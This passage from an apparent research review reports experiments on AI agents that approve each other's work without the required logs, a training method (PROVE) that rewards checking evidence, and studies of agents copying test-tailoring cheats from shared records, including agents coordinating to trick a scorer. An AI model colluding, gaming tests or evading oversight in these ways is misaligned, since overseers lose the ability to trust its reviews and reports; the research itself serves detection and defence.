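Replacing one agent only partly solved the problem. When there was no reward, the newcomer never accepted work without the log, but the remaining agent still did so in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. When the reward continued, the newcomer often started doing this too. Mutual approval returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new.

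The most effective change was to let the agents send complete logs, and it worked without a penalty or a fresh memory. When Cahyono then gave the agents deliberately faulty work to review, colluding agents from two of the models accepted none of it, and those from the third accepted 2 of 45 pieces. Developers should therefore check first whether their agents can follow the rules they have been given. This won't always be enough, because a real log may be too long to send or read in full, and an agent may be able to save effort by skipping it.

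### Rewarding the evidence

Luo and colleagues tried to train the habit out of the model. Their method, PROVE, leaves the game and its feedback unchanged, so the agents still find out that they were wrong to reject correct work. But the training program uses a different reward to update the weights:

| Did the complete log arrive? | Verdict | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Right | +1 |
| Yes | Wrong | −1 |
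| No | Reject | 0 |
| No | Accept | −1 |

Rejecting now earns more than accepting when an agent doesn't have the log, whatever the value of *p*. With the log, a correct verdict earns +1, so an agent earns more by getting the log than by rejecting everything. Agents could send complete logs in some training games, so they had a chance to learn this.

A single game can involve hundreds of calls to the model, and only two per episode produce verdicts. PROVE therefore gives each call a reward for the result it most directly affects:

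- A verdict receives its own reward from the table.
- A message receives the average reward of both agents' verdicts, because it can help either of them to check the work.
- A private note receives the reward for the agent's next verdict.
- A call made while solving the agent's own task receives +1 if the final answer is correct and −1 if it isn't.

The training program plays each sequence of tasks four times and compares each call with the corresponding calls in the other three games. Suppose in episode 3, an agent accepts without the log in three games and rejects in the fourth. The rewards are −1, −1, −1 and 0, and GRPO turns them into advantages of about −0.58 for each acceptance and +1.73 for the rejection. If each game received only one overall score, training could reinforce a blind approval in an otherwise good game.

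Rewarding agents for their own tasks also mattered. After four training updates, a version of PROVE without this reward had solved 80.8% of its tasks, compared with 86.7% for the full method. Its agents also colluded more often, in 25.0% of episodes compared with 8.3%. The same weights do the work and review it, so training them only on reviewing can make the work worse.

#### What changed after training

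The full training used 192 games of six episodes each and adjusted only a small set of weights added to Qwen3.6-27B. Luo and colleagues then tested the model on ten new task sequences of ten episodes each. The first three rows of the table are for games in which the log couldn't be sent.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both agents accepted | 65.0% | 1.0% |
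| Games with at least one such episode | 100% | 10% |
| Individual verdicts that accepted without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Tasks solved correctly | 87.0% | 86.5% |

This is a large improvement with no detectable loss of ability, and it lasted beyond the six episodes used in training. In episodes 7 to 10, both trained agents accepted only 2.5% of the time, compared with 97.5% for untrained agents.

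The trained agents faced more pressure to relax the rule than the untrained ones, but they gave in less often. They rejected more often, so they found out more often that they had been wrong (164 times, compared with 50 before training). When this happened, the untrained agents wrote a note relaxing the rule 78% of the time, and 72% of those notes led to an acceptance in the next episode. The trained agents wrote such a note 32% of the time, and 9% of those notes led to an acceptance in the next episode.

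To test whether the improvement came only from the partner's changed behavior, Luo and colleagues paired a trained agent with an untrained one. The trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, close to its rate with a trained partner, while the untrained agent did so in 69.0%. The training therefore made the reviewer itself more reliable, but not its untrained partner. The improvement also held when the researchers reworded the rule and when they halved or doubled the message limit.

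The results were weaker in games where the agents could send the complete log. The trained agents still accepted without it in 33.0% of verdicts, down from 47.5%. Some of these cases were technicalities, such as a complete log in a slightly different format. Under a looser check, the rate was 21.0%, down from 35.0%. The model became very good at refusing when the complete log couldn't be sent, but was less consistent about waiting for it when it could. Waiting matters more in practice, because a developer would normally want agents to be able to approve good work.

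These results all come from one training run and one kind of rule. The main effect is too large to be an accident of the ten test sequences, but nobody has tested whether a model trained this way also follows other reviewing rules.

#### What the reward depends on

PROVE works because a program, rather than a model, checks whether the evidence has arrived, so the agents can't earn the reward by persuading a judge. The program removes the spaces from the log, cuts it into consecutive 50-character pieces, and looks for each piece in the messages. The log counts as received if at least 99% of the pieces appear exactly.

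Many useful rules have this form. A developer could forbid agents to approve a program before it passes its tests, or to approve an analysis before the reviewer has received the data. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't cover rules that require judgment, such as a rule that medical advice must have adequate support. An agent could tamper with a log it can access, so they suggest digital signatures or logs that nobody can edit.

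Even a genuine log doesn't guarantee a careful review, since the program confirms only that the text arrived. Agents have an incentive to read it because they are rewarded for correct verdicts. Both that reward and the reward for their own tasks require an answer key. PROVE needs less human judgment than it may seem to, but it still needs ground truth about the work, which is missing on the tasks where developers most want help with oversight.

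### Cheating that agents copy

In the approval game, an agent develops its bad habit from its own experience, but agents can also learn one from another agent's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments, each with its design and predictions recorded before it began. The experiments involved 20,111 agents and six commercial models, but about 80% of the agents used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

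Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests expected the wrong answer, so correct code would always fail that test. Agents were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

#### How the first cheat appears

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty, so they had nobody to copy. Vaid calls this spontaneous cheating.

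The cause was a sentence in the team instructions, not teamwork itself. The sentence explained that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, but it didn't change the rule against cheating. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 did.

#### Accepted and rejected cheats

Most agents cheated once the record contained an accepted cheat. In the team experiment, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A later experiment controlled what the record contained. Adding a single accepted cheat to a record with none raised the share of agents that cheated from 44% to 96% with GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra.

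Correctly rejecting a cheat doesn't necessarily stop other agents from copying it. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the agent responsible, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, 59 went on to cheat, nearly always after seeing that the reviewer had rejected it.

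Vaid suggests two reasons for the copying. Agents may treat an "accepted" label as permission, and they often cited it in their reasoning. The shared record also shows them how to cheat, because it contains working code that passes a test no honest solution can pass. After a rejection, agents no longer have that permission, but they can still see the code. If this is right, a system that catches a cheat should also remove it from the record, although Vaid did not test this.

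#### New tasks and larger networks

Vaid then gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Among those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. The effect mostly depended on the agent still having the whole conversation in its context. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

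Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread. Each agent could see the latest code from six neighbours, without labels. One agent in each network was set up to cheat in every round, and 64 were set up to submit honest work. On one problem, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so a planted cheat doesn't always spread.

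Some of the cheating in these networks probably had another cause. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest colleagues fail the faulty test, while none cheated when the record was empty. Honest failures can apparently make cheating more attractive by showing agents that honest attempts don't work.

#### Warnings and honest examples

A warning from an honest agent in the team's chat reduced cheating considerably, but the timing mattered. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record contained an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted the cheat. This may help explain an episode recounted in Import AI's *DeepMind’s cheating math agents; populist AI policies; and Forethought theorizes a nightwatchman* (2026), in which cheating spread among Google DeepMind's mathematics agents even though some of them protested.

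Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. This should prevent most false acceptances where such tests exist. Without them, the system has nothing better to rely on than an overseer's opinion, and one mistaken approval could affect every agent that reads the record.

#### Large differences between models

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) reports a much smaller average effect from a separate preregistered experiment. The researchers placed 1,260 agents in teams of three, gave each agent a different impossible programming task, and told it that its previous three attempts had failed. A scripted fourth team member then said it had cheated, said it had reported the faulty test, or stayed silent.

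| Model | Cheated with a silent colleague | With an honest colleague | With a cheating colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.3% | 45.0% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78.3% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 83.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven models | 62.9% | 55.7% | 66.2% |

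The averages combine a large effect on DeepSeek with almost none on most of the other models. Four of the seven models either nearly always cheated or never did, so a colleague could have little influence on them. Most GPT-5.6 Sol agents had written the expected answer into their code before the colleague sent its message, and none of them read it. The message also described only a cheat on a different task, whereas Vaid's agents could see working code for their own problem, often labelled as accepted by the system.

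Across all the models, the honest colleague reduced cheating by more than the cheating one increased it. So honest examples may be an easy safeguard, at least for models whose behavior isn't already fixed. But in a smaller set of teams that mixed models from different companies, the honest colleague didn't reduce cheating.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments either. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. So copying isn't inevitable, and the choice of model can matter more than the design of the team. But a model that behaves well in one setting may not do so in another. Vaid cites an experiment in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 4.6 was among the models that most often approved work without the log.

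### From exposure to training

Vaid and Ozer and colleagues tested how agents behave after seeing a cheat. Every agent's weights stayed fixed, so the experiments don't show what agents would learn if training rewarded them for copying it. Vaid's result with the fresh agents suggests that most of the effect disappears when the conversation ends. Training could make the effect permanent, for example if a developer fine-tuned a model on a team's accepted work and some of that work was cheating. The models that learned from each other's votes were vulnerable to a similar problem, because both were rewarded when they made the same mistake.

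Outside these controlled tests, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents in OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation coordinated for days to trick their scorer. OpenAI thinks the agents' unauthorised communication began as a side effect of multi-agent training (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). *Social Sanction Gaming gives Multi-Agent AIs Powerful Control over their Reinforcement* (Khoriaty and Riché, 2026) describes a further possibility, that agents could influence what training reinforces by helping other agents whose behaviour they prefer and hindering the rest. The paper calls this speculative, and nobody has tested it.
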